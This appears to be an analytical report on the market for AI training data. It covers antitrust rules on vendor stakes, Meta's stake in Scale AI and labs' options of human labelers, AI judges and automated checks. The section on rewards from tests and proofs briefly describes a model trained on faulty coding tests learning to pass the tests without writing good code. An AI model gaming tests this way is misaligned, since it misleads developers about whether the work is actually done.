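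The owner could try to pay for the vendor's cooperation, for example by placing an overpriced order. To make up for the vendor's loss, it would have to overpay by $80 million. It would get 49% of that back through its shares, leaving a net cost of about $41 million, but it would still bear $39 million of the original loss. Its total cost would be $80 million, the same as for a full owner. Any lab could offer the vendor that much for an exclusive contract without owning any shares. So without control, a stake makes foreclosure cheaper only if the vendor's managers act against the interests of its other shareholders.

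A vendor's managers might favor its owner even if no one has decided to harm a rival. The owner may also be the vendor's biggest customer, or may have hired its former chief executive, and managers may want to please it. When experts are scarce, they may choose to serve the owner first.

### What the rules cover

US law applies to small stakes as well as full takeovers. The Clayton Act prohibits buying all or part of a company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, written mostly for stakes in competitors, names three dangers of partial ownership: the investor may influence the company, may compete less hard because it shares in the company's profits, and may see confidential information. The first danger remains even with nonvoting shares, which can still provide opportunities to "prevent, delay, or discourage important competitive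 initiatives".

The agencies generally infer that a merged firm has or is close to monopoly power if it controls more than half of the market for an input its rivals use. Scale had about 27% of the market for expert data in 2025, by the earlier calculation. But the agencies can still object to a deal when the share is below 50%, especially if customers depend heavily on the input.

The guidelines come from the Biden administration, and the heads of both agencies announced in February 2025 that they would keep them, as the law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported. Many lawyers had expected the new administration to drop them. The agencies don't appear to have replaced them since, and *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) quotes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawyer as finding them helpful for AI mergers. The guidelines describe how the agencies assess mergers,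 but they don't bind the courts.

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on December 7, 2026, which will apply to mergers notified from January 1, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Until then, the 2008 guidelines on non-horizontal mergers, those between companies that don't compete directly, remain in use. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists updated guidance on foreclosure among the changes, though the final wording may differ from the April draft.

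The draft states that minority stakes can lead to foreclosure, but it normally excludes those under 5% unless they come with additional rights or links. However, EU merger control applies only when someone acquires control of a company. A lab that bought 49% of a vendor without gaining control would generally not need the Commission's approval, whereas US agencies could challenge the purchase.

### Illumina and Grail

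The most useful precedent comes from cancer testing. In 2020, Illumina agreed to buy back Grail, a company it had founded and then spun off, for about $8 billion. Grail and its rivals were developing blood tests that look for many cancers at once, and Illumina was the dominant maker of the DNA sequencing machines they used.

The FTC's case followed the three questions closely. Illumina could harm Grail's rivals because they had no good alternative to its machines and would have needed years to redesign their tests. It could, for example, raise its prices. In 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that Illumina had many ways to harm them, including "making late deliveries or subtly reducing the level of support services".

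Illumina's incentive to shut out Grail's rivals came from the increase in its stake in Grail. Before the deal it owned 14.5% of Grail's shares, so if a rival's customer switched to Grail and brought in $100 of profit, Illumina's share was $14.50. After the deal it would be the full $100. With the smaller stake, Illumina would have borne all of the profit lost by cutting off rivals and received only a small part of Grail's gain. A lab that buys a minority stake in its data vendor is in the opposite position, because it keeps all of its own gain from shutting out rival labs and bears only part of the vendor's lost profit.

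On the third question, Illumina argued that Grail's rivals had no comparable tests on sale yet, so there was little competition to harm. The court accepted that competition to develop the tests already mattered. AI labs similarly compete to develop models that won't come out for months.

Illumina also offered every US customer a 12-year supply contract. It promised them the same access and prices as Grail, steep price cuts over the following years, and arbitration of disputes. The FTC rejected the offer and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. The appeals court found that the evidence supported the FTC's other conclusions, but that the FTC had held the offer to too high a standard. Illumina needed to show only that the contracts would make a substantial loss of competition unlikely, not that they would remove all the harm. The court sent the case back, but Illumina gave up and spun Grail off in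 2024.

(The Commission had also prohibited the merger, but the EU's highest court later ruled that it had lacked jurisdiction.)

Similar contracts may not protect labs. The European Commission is generally skeptical of them, arguing that a contract works only if it clearly names every practical way of harming the customer, the customer can notice a violation and prove it in court, and the court can remedy it in time. Data contracts would have difficulty meeting each of these conditions. A lab can list prices and delivery dates, but it can't easily prove that a vendor assigned its best doctors to someone else, and a six-week project would end long before a judge ruled.

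### AT&T and Time Warner

The US government lost the other leading case. In 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T, which owned the satellite TV company DirecTV, from buying Time Warner, whose channels included CNN and TNT. Rival TV companies needed those channels. The government argued that the merger would make the threat of a blackout more credible, so rivals would have to pay more, though it didn't predict that AT&T would withhold the channels permanently.

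The same logic applies to the $200 million data contract. Before a merger, a breakdown in negotiations would cost the vendor $80 million. Suppose a lab then buys the whole vendor, and a breakdown would drive away 4% of the rival's revenue, earning the owner $40 million. The owner's net loss from a breakdown is now only $40 million, so it can hold out for a higher price. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the $40 million difference, and the rival pays $20 million more for the same data, even though the vendor never refuses to supply it.

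A judge rejected the government's case in 2018, more because of its evidence than its logic, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019. The government's economic model relied on estimates of how many subscribers would leave after a blackout and where they would go, and the judge found those estimates unreliable. Earlier mergers between TV distributors and channel owners had not visibly raised prices. The government's own expert expected the merger to save AT&T's customers about $350 million a year by eliminating double marginalization.

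Time Warner's Turner division had also offered distributors seven years of arbitration, with no blackouts during a dispute. A similar promise from a data vendor would be less practical, because it is much harder to judge whether a thousand rubrics are as good as last year's than to see whether CNN is on the air or compare its price with past contracts.

As Barnett notes, the appeals court required the government to show, with facts specific to the case, that the merger was likely to harm competition. To stop a lab from buying a vendor, the government would need convincing estimates of departure and diversion rates for AI products. Those might be hard to get in a market where the leading model changes every few months.

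### Learning rivals' plans

A lab that owned a vendor could also learn about rivals' planned products from their orders, even if it didn't restrict their supply. It could then release competing products first. Rivals might then put less effort into such projects because they would expect the lab to copy them.

Rivals may leave a vendor to keep their confidential information from its owner, even if the vendor never passes any on. The US Department of Justice treats their departure as a possible harm in itself, because they may have to accept a less suitable supplier or worse terms. In the profit test, a 49% owner loses the same $39 million whether a $200 million customer leaves or is cut off, so the loss alone doesn't show that the owner planned to shut anyone out. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the EU draft treats access to commercially sensitive information as a separate category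 of harm.

FTC staff raised similar concerns about AI in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineering talent, make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. The staff did not find that any of the companies had broken the law.

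### The case against intervening in AI partnerships

Barnett finds little basis for antitrust action against partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Most of these partnerships are nonexclusive, so an investor can't easily deny its rivals a developer's technology or keep the developer from using other suppliers. Microsoft began as OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal, which it dropped in October. OpenAI has signed cloud deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and has licensed its chatbot to Apple. Barnett argues that if Microsoft had hoped to keep OpenAI to itself, it plainly failed.

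Barnett also argues that without Microsoft's money and computers, OpenAI might never have become a serious competitor to Google, because training large models costs billions of dollars and venture capitalists might not have taken the risk. Regulators who object to such a partnership should therefore be able to name a realistic alternative that would have brought the newcomer into the market just as quickly. Barnett calls the analysis tentative because the market is so young.

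Parts of this argument apply to data vendors. They also usually sell to several labs, and if a vendor keeps doing so under a new owner, rivals are not completely shut out. But the financing argument is weaker for data vendors, because vendors such as Surge have grown large without outside investment.

Nonexclusive contracts also protect labs less against leaks. They let a vendor serve competing labs at the same time, so if one lab buys a stake in the vendor, its rivals' information could leak to that lab.

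## Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a vendor that also worked for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Within days some of those customers were preparing to leave, although there were no reports that Scale had refused them anything. The deal is therefore a good test of whether a lab that buys into a vendor hurts its rivals or mainly hurts itself and the vendor.

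### What Meta bought

The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Its previous funding round, in spring 2024, had valued it at $13.8 billion, according to The Standard's *Meta to pay nearly US$15 billion for Scale AI stake*. At that earlier valuation, 49% would have cost about $6.8 billion, roughly $7.5 billion less than Meta paid. The difference presumably paid for some mixture of Scale's growth since 2024, future data and the services of its founder, Alexandr Wang.

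Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, as Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported, but Wang stayed on Scale's board when he left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" lab. He is now Scale's chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). As a director, Wang has a legal duty to Scale and all its shareholders, but his main job is to make Meta's models better than those of Scale's other customers.

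Few other people moved. Wang took about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees with him, Forbes reports.

The deal also included future supplies of data. *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Scale must do future work for Meta in return for a large part of the money, which makes the investment partly an advance payment. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* adds that Meta agreed to increase its spending with Scale dramatically. The terms don't make Scale exclusive to Meta, and Scale promised to keep serving its other customers. But the prepayment gives Scale's managers another reason to serve Meta first.

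### Why customers left

Before Meta announced the deal, a source told Platformer that Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to stop using it, because Meta might learn something useful from what they ordered.

Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to spend about $200 million with it in 2025. Within a day of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties and had already talked to other vendors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*).

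OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first said that the company would keep working with Scale because it bought from many vendors and didn't want to "ice the ecosystem". A few days later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI was leaving. The spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. They also said that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal, because it had decided over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could offer. It had turned to newer vendors such as Mercor.

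OpenAI might have preferred to say that it had outgrown Scale whatever its reason for leaving, but Forbes had reported on the wind-down before the spokesperson confirmed it. Ticong reports in *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab* that Scale had denied any change in OpenAI's spending. OpenAI's departure is therefore weak evidence of the Meta deal's effect. Google's departure is much stronger evidence, because Google had set aside a large budget for Scale and changed its plans within days.

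Other vendors quickly pursued Scale's customers. Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, claimed $50 million in potential contracts within two weeks, and Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, said demand had tripled "overnight" (VnExpress' *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*). Lord compared the situation to a carmaker letting a competitor into its factory. Both men were promoting their own companies, but their claims fit the other evidence that labs could find alternatives quickly. Even if all of Turing's potential contracts went ahead, they would be worth a quarter of what Google alone had planned to spend with Scale.

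### Meta's own researchers preferred other vendors

By August 2025, researchers in TBD Labs, the core of Meta's superintelligence effort, were training new models on data from Scale's competitors Surge and Mercor. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* cites several anonymous sources who said these researchers considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with the two competitors. Meta had used both companies before it set up TBD Labs, so buying from them does not by itself show dissatisfaction with Scale.

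Ruben Mayer, one of the executives who had followed Wang to Meta, left after two months. TechCrunch's sources said he had overseen data operations outside TBD Labs. Mayer disputed this and said he had belonged to the lab "from day one", according to OODA Loop's *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI*.

If the researchers' view was common at Meta, it weakens the idea that the company had captured an essential supply. Meta owned nearly half of Scale and had paid it in advance, so it had every reason to use Scale's data. If Meta's leading researchers still wanted data from other vendors, rivals that lost access to Scale probably did not lose much.

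The stake didn't end Meta's need for other sources of data either. Meta was still a large customer of Mercor until the breach in March 2026. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, engineers in a 6,500-person unit were in open revolt after the company drafted some of them to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious".

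### Scale after the deal

In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo quoted by OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*, interim chief executive Jason Droege blamed too many layers of management and bureaucracy after rapid growth, and "shifts in market demand". Scale planned to hire again later that year, but in the units that serve businesses and governments (GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*).

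The change also affected labelers. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that in late 2025 contractors complained of lower pay, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work, and that more of them were leaving the platform. By then investors had also significantly cut their valuations of Scale.

Yet Scale's revenue grew by nearly 15% in 2025, to a record of just under $1 billion. The company signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter, according to *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026).

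Before the deal, Scale had expected revenue of more than $2 billion in 2025, according to The Standard, but it fell short by over $1 billion. Google's departure can explain only a small part of the gap. If Google had spent half of its $200 million by June, Scale lost about $100 million from it in 2025. The rest must have come from other customers, from work that OpenAI was already taking elsewhere, or from a forecast that was too optimistic.

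*Scale AI pivots to AI reliability post-Meta deal*, PulseAugur's automated summary of Forbes's reporting, attributes part of Scale's revenue to a multi-year service agreement with Meta, its new shareholder. Total revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many independent labs still trusted Scale. If Meta's orders replaced Google's, the total would look healthy even though Scale had lost its largest outside customer.

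Droege shifted investment from labeling toward custom AI applications. In September 2025 he said the two businesses were each bringing in several hundred million dollars (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025)). Military work also grew quickly. The $500 million Pentagon contract of May 2026 replaced an eight-month-old contract worth up to $100 million.

Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, replaced Droege as head of Scale on August 10, 2026. He was chief executive of Illumina when it bought Grail, so he has unusual experience with disputes over vertical acquisitions. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that, when Scale appointed him, it expected applications to overtake data within 18 months, or by about January 2028. DeSouza said he also expected demand for labeling to keep growing.

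In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which works for the leading labs. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was restructuring the team and still investing in that business (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees by mid-2026, about 200 fewer than when Meta invested.

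### Have Google and OpenAI come back?

Faisal says the frontier data team serves labs "including OpenAI and Google", which suggests that both have returned. The other evidence for this is weaker. In November 2025, Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, had said that the company still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", but he wouldn't name any (Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025)).

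| Date | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving | It could have returned since |
| June 2025 | Reuters reported that Google planned to leave | Anonymous sources described a plan, not a completed exit |
| November 2025 | Cinelli said that Scale worked with all the major labs | He was reassuring customers and gave no names |
| December 1, 2026 | Sina Finance listed Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Pentagon as customers | The list may be incomplete |
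| December 6, 2026 | Faisal named OpenAI and Google | The phrase may describe Scale's past customers |

Neither lab has confirmed a return in any of these reports. Google may never have left completely, since a company that moves "much of" its work can keep a small contract. The safest conclusion is that both labs greatly reduced or ended their work with Scale in 2025, and that nobody has established how much they buy from it today. The size of any orders matters more than whether they exist, because a lab could buy a routine batch of translations from Scale without trusting it with the guidelines for its next model.

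### The letter to the FTC

In August 2025, twelve public interest groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In their letter, Public Knowledge's *Investigate Meta's de facto vertical acquisition of Scale AI* (2025), they argue that the investment, Wang's move and his seat on Scale's board together amount to a merger in all but name. In their view, Meta can now deny rivals a critical input or raise its cost, and can also see their plans and methods. They add that Meta has a history of buying or burying competitors, which the FTC had already alleged in its lawsuit over Instagram and WhatsApp. (A federal judge ruled for Meta in that lawsuit in November 2025.)

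The concern about information is well founded, since the customers evidently shared it. The claim about denying supply is weaker, because customers can't easily leave a real chokepoint, and the groups that call Scale one also report that Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI had all ended their contracts within weeks. The groups also overstated those departures. They cited Reuters for the claim that Google, Microsoft and xAI had ended their contracts, but according to Nolan's account of the Reuters report, Google was planning to leave and the other two were only looking to pull back.

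Sumit Sharma of NextGen Competition, one of the groups, told Axios that the harm extended to social media and advertising. For that to happen, the stake would have to improve Meta's models or weaken its rivals', which nobody has yet shown, and the resulting advantage would have to keep users or advertisers from leaving Meta.

### Did Meta have to report the deal?

The groups misdescribe the law when they accuse Meta of choosing a stake "just below the 50% threshold for mandatory reporting". The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies of large acquisitions in advance. For purchases of a corporation's shares, the basic test is the value of the voting securities the buyer will hold, and the threshold in 2025 was $126.4 million. A 49% voting stake in Scale would have been worth more than a hundred times that, so Meta would have had to report it just as it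 would a 51% stake.

Meta probably didn't have to file because its Scale shares carry no votes. The FTC's rules define voting securities as those that entitle the holder to vote for a company's directors, now or after conversion into other shares. Buying nonvoting shares in a corporation doesn't normally require a filing, however large the stake is. If the shares can convert into voting ones, the buyer may have to file before converting them. The 50% figure appears elsewhere in the rules, such as in the definition of control and the treatment of partnerships, which may explain the groups' mistake.

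Their suspicion could still be right even though they picked the wrong number. Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, cited a more useful rule in a February 2026 letter published by Warren's office (2026). Under that rule, the agencies must disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the transaction. The FTC would need evidence that Meta chose nonvoting shares to avoid a review and that it had in substance acquired voting shares or control. The obvious place to look would be emails about why the lawyers chose that structure.

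A late filing would cost Meta little. The maximum penalty in 2025 was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a full year, about 0.14% of what Meta paid. Reporting matters mainly because it gives the agencies time to examine a deal before it closes. The agencies can also challenge a purchase that nobody had to report, because the Clayton Act covers stock of any kind.

### What the agencies have done

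The senators were writing about a wider practice they call "reverse acqui-hiring", in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology or buys a minority stake, leaving the rest of the business behind. Besides the Scale deal, they named Google's $2.4 billion agreement with the coding startup Windsurf and Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq. They asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that break the law.

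Scale fits the description only loosely. Meta hired fewer than 1% of its employees, and Scale kept selling to other customers under its own name. Microsoft, by contrast, hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024. But the Scale deal raises a problem that buying a small competitor does not, because Scale already held confidential material from Meta's rivals.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had announced on January 16, 2026 that the agency would investigate acqui-hires by large technology companies. According to the senators, the agencies had already looked into several earlier deals, including Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. Ferguson's announcement was about the practice in general, so it doesn't show that the FTC opened a case on Scale. Press reports in December 2026 still described Scale as backed by Meta, which suggests that the agencies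 had not forced Meta to sell its stake.

### Who bore the cost?

Meta's ability to harm rivals through Scale was limited from the start, because Scale had only about a quarter of the market for expert data and labs could buy elsewhere. Labelers could move too, and many left Scale when the work ran out. After Google left, Meta could no longer use Scale to delay or degrade Google's data. A lab that stayed would be more vulnerable, especially if it bought something that only Scale could supply at short notice.

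It is less clear whether Meta had an incentive to harm rivals. Meta presumably knew that Scale expected rivals to leave, and it went ahead anyway. If it had wanted to spy on their orders or quietly lower the quality of their data, it would have needed them to stay. Someone who suspects foreclosure could argue that driving them away was part of the plan, but the simpler explanation is that Meta wanted Wang and a guaranteed supply of data, and accepted the loss of Scale's other customers. Nolan, too, judged that Wang was Mark Zuckerberg's main gain from the deal.

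Rivals that left Scale may have lost less than Scale did. Suppose that Google moved $100 million of work to new vendors that charged 10% more, adding $10 million to its bill. At the 40% profit margin assumed in the earlier foreclosure example, Scale would have lost $40 million, of which Meta's share was about $20 million. Google's extra bill would have matched Scale's loss only if the new vendors had charged 40% more. Meta has also risked far more on the value of its shares in Scale. Each 10% fall in Scale's valuation costs Meta about $1.4 billion on paper, seven times what Google had planned to spend with Scale for the year.

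Delay could have harmed Google more than higher prices did. Google would have had to repeat calibration with new labelers. If demand at Handshake really tripled overnight, the company is unlikely to have tripled its supply of qualified experts as quickly. A lab in the middle of training might have had to wait or use less data. Labs that already used several vendors, as Friar said OpenAI did, would have lost less time.

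The quality of rivals' data may even have improved after they left Scale. OpenAI said it needed more expertise than Scale had, some of Meta's own researchers agreed, and Google's projects at Scale had reportedly attracted a lot of spam. Leaving might have been a good idea even without the Meta deal.

The remaining vendors probably gained the most. As labs turned away from Scale, they had one fewer large supplier to bargain with, which should have made it easier for Surge and Mercor to raise prices, though the growth in Mercor's gross margin is only weak evidence that they did. The shift may also have increased the overlap between labs' suppliers. If Google moved its comparisons from Scale to a vendor that already worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, all three would be more likely to train on judgments from the same labelers. That could affect alignment more than a temporary rise in prices would.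 Some of the work may instead have gone to smaller vendors, which would have reduced the overlap.

The labs' purchasing records could settle much of this. They would show the price per accepted item, the time from order to delivery, the share of items the lab rejected and how much each batch improved a model, for the same kind of task before and after June 2025. An investigator could then compare labs that had relied heavily on Scale with labs that had bought little from it. That comparison would probably understate the harm, because Scale's former customers were bidding for the same experts as everyone else and may have raised prices for all buyers.

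Judging Meta's conduct would require Scale's records. Its contract with Meta would show whether Meta's orders take priority, and delivery dates would show whether the remaining labs waited longer than Meta. Access logs could reveal whether anyone opened a rival's files without a good reason, but not what Wang and his colleagues remembered when they left.

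## What labs can do to depend less on a few vendors

When OpenAI stopped buying from Scale AI, it turned to newer vendors such as Mercor. This kind of switch keeps a lab's plans away from Meta, but the lab still relies on an outside company to choose its labelers and check their work. Other options go further, but most still solve only part of the problem.

### Giving two vendors the same items

Splitting an order between two vendors protects a lab if one of them raises its prices, loses data to hackers or sells a stake to a rival lab. It makes the labels more varied only if the two vendors' labelers judge differently. To check whether they do, the lab needs both vendors to label some of the same items, because it can't tell from labels on different items.

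Suppose a lab is buying 50,000 comparisons. It picks 1,000 at random and has two labelers at each of two vendors judge each one under identical guidelines. It mixes these items in with ordinary work so that neither vendor takes special care over them, shuffles which answer comes first, and asks for an anonymous ID for each labeler. At $5 a label, the 4,000 labels cost $20,000, or 8% of the main order's price.

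Labelers at the same vendor disagree too, so the lab should look at how much more often labelers from different vendors disagree:

excess disagreement = disagreement between vendors − average disagreement within a vendor

If labelers independently choose between A and B, the disagreement rate between vendors exceeds the average rate within them by the mean of (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a labeler from each vendor picks A on a given item. Suppose two labelers from the same vendor disagree on 27% of items, as OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors did, and two from different vendors disagree on 31%. The excess is 0.04, and its square root is 0.2, so the two vendors' labelers typically differ by about 20 percentage points in how likely they are to pick a given answer, even though the disagreement rates differ by only 4 points.

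With 1,000 items, chance typically moves the excess by about one point, so an excess of four points would be a clear result. The lab can then look for a pattern. If one vendor's labelers choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the other's 50%, the lab can address that habit in the guidelines.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) made a similar comparison using MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowd picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for settling split votes. A lab should therefore compare individual labels, or at least choose its rule before it sees the results.

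Comparing only the models' final rankings could hide these differences. MultiPref's six models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels, although a model's win rate typically differed by about two points between the two groups. Jha estimates that with ten models, at least one would change places 86% of the time.

The choice of test items matters too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality, so a test made up of easy comparisons could make two vendors look more alike than they are.

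A low excess doesn't prove that the labels are good, because the vendors may employ some of the same people, or both groups may misread the same instruction. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared students, crowdworkers, experts and a language model, and attributed the systematic misreadings that remained to ambiguous guidelines. To catch such errors, a lab could have its own specialists judge 100 or so of the shared items. The test also requires showing the same guidelines and unreleased answers to two vendors, either of which might leak them.

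### Hiring labelers directly

A lab that employs its own labelers knows who made each judgment and doesn't have to show its guidelines to a company that also works for its rivals. The best-known example is xAI, which calls its labelers AI tutors. It added about 700 people to the team between February and September 2025 and then laid off 500, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). At the same time, xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance.

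The expansion doesn't seem to have gone smoothly. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* describes a hiring freeze, more layoffs in March 2026, and the departure of the managers who ran medical, legal, scientific and financial training. In June an engineer from Starlink took over the team, which still had hundreds of experts (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026).

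xAI's tutors earn $45 to $100 an hour. If 500 of them worked full time, their wages would come to about $45–100 million a year, and the lab would have to pay them even in weeks when it had little for them to do. A vendor contract might end after six weeks. An in-house team also can't easily produce 200 cardiologists at short notice, which may be why xAI was a customer of Scale as well.

Labelers hired directly by a lab share managers, training and an employer, so their errors could be at least as correlated as those of a vendor's contractors. But if several labs each hired their own labelers, the labs' errors would probably have less in common than if they used the same vendors.

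Chinese labs combine the two approaches in different ways. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek has staff dedicated to buying data, and that researchers at Chinese labs may label data themselves while waiting for computing time. Moonshot reportedly buys little from outside, though it may have bought the practice environments that SemiAnalysis traced to Surge. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which could all afford large teams of their own, bought more from outside in 2026.

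### Using a model as the judge

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to replace some human labels with a model's judgments. The method begins with a written list of principles, the constitution. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to those principles, and the lab trains on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers, picks the one that better fits a principle, and so produces preference data without a labeler. According to Toloka's *claude models explained*, Anthropic still uses its constitution, most recently revised in January 2026, to help generate preference rankings. (Toloka sells data work itself.)

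AI feedback costs far less than human feedback. Lambert puts the price of one AI judgment at under a cent, so 100,000 comparisons would cost less than $1,000, whereas human ones would cost $100,000 to $1 million. A lab that uses its own model as the judge also doesn't have to book labelers weeks ahead or send its guidelines to anyone.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. The first half seems too generous to human labelers, who can also share biases, but the second half fits the evidence better. In *TaP* (2025), language models that judged the same 300 pairs of answers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models' agreement could reflect a shared bias, as could the people's.

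Jha found that three AI judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. One possible reason is that the models had learned from crowdworkers' preferences in training, but Jha couldn't test this because the developers haven't said where their preference data came from. If so, a lab that uses one of these models as a judge could pick up those crowdworkers' preferences without ever hiring them.

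Labs that use the same AI judge, or judges with similar training, could end up with the same errors, much as they could by sharing a vendor. No published study has measured how often leading labs' judges make the same mistakes, but models from different companies make similar errors on other tasks. A small lab that rents a judge from OpenAI or Google also replaces dependence on a vendor with dependence on a competitor.

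Some faults are easier to fix. Jha's judges reversed their verdicts on 24–45% of items when the two answers swapped places, so a lab should get a verdict in both orders. One judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of items when only the format of its verdict changed.

Lambert expects human data to remain necessary and describes mixed systems that send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Such a system would need far fewer human labels, but each would have more influence, so a lab would still have to worry about who provided them.

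### Rewards from tests and proofs

For some tasks, a lab needs neither a labeler nor a judge. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or check every step of a formal proof. Lambert also gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check that, and a lab can turn the results into comparisons by pairing a poem that follows the rule with one that doesn't.

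These rewards don't depend on labelers' tastes, but the checks can be wrong. Huxiu reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found substantial faults in 82 of them (59.4%). A model trained on faulty tests would learn to pass the tests rather than write good code. A proof checker is more reliable, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant to prove.

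Automatic checks also can't determine whether a chatbot should sound cheerful to a grieving user, or how cautious it should be about ibuprofen. The goldfish poem can pass the test and still be bad. Labs have therefore been able to reduce their use of labelers most in mathematics and coding, and less where alignment depends on people's judgment.

### How much human feedback the labs still use

Anthropic and Google still use human preferences, but neither publishes how many. Anthropic is the company best known for AI feedback, yet it still pays people to compare answers. The system card it released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in 2026 mentions "data work platforms" whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. It doesn't name the platforms or give the number of workers.

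Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data among the model's training material, as does a summary of Gemini's training data that Google (2026) published for the EU in July. Documentation for Google's open models is no clearer. NVIDIA's description of Gemma 4 lists the training data's labeling method as "Undisclosed".

Even an exact percentage of human labels could understate how much a lab depends on them. If a lab used a million AI judgments and 50,000 human ones, people would have supplied under 5% of the labels. But those 50,000 might cover the most sensitive questions, or the lab might use them to evaluate its AI judge.

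Lambert's account of the industry suggests that AI-generated data can replace human data more easily for some types of data than for others. Models now write most example answers because they do it better than most people can at scale. In academic experiments, AI preferences often work about as well as human ones, but leading labs still treat their human preference data as an advantage over competitors. Labs also still need people to write benchmarks and establish correct answers.

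### Do rubrics and practice environments help?

A rubric reduces the number of human judgments a lab needs, because the lab can use one expert's list of criteria to grade thousands of answers. A rubric also goes out of date more slowly than a comparison between two answers. The lab can read a rubric and change a bad criterion, but it can't easily see why a labeler preferred one answer to another.

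But labs buy many of their rubrics from the same vendors that sell comparisons, and the rubrics are getting longer. Huxiu reports that some tasks need more than 100 criteria. ExpertEval, a collection by the Chinese vendor UniPat, has 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each, or roughly 70,000 criteria in all. Mercor estimates that labs have obtained only 2–5% of the data they need, though it has an interest in saying so.

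Practice environments also need experts. Huxiu describes a task in which a boss writes only that he wants to meet someone in Shanghai next week. The model then has to find the person in old messages, check the calendar and book tickets in a simulated company. The software can confirm that an email went out, but an expert has to define what makes the arrangements good. Since buying Deeptune, Mercor can supply both the software and the experts.

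Lambert reproduces instructions for having a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria from a question and an ideal answer. This is much cheaper than paying an expert for ten hours, but the lab still needs the ideal answer, and the rubric may omit criteria that depend on knowledge the model lacks. A lab could test this by having a model and experts from two vendors write rubrics for the same 50 tasks, then checking how often the three rubrics rank answers differently.

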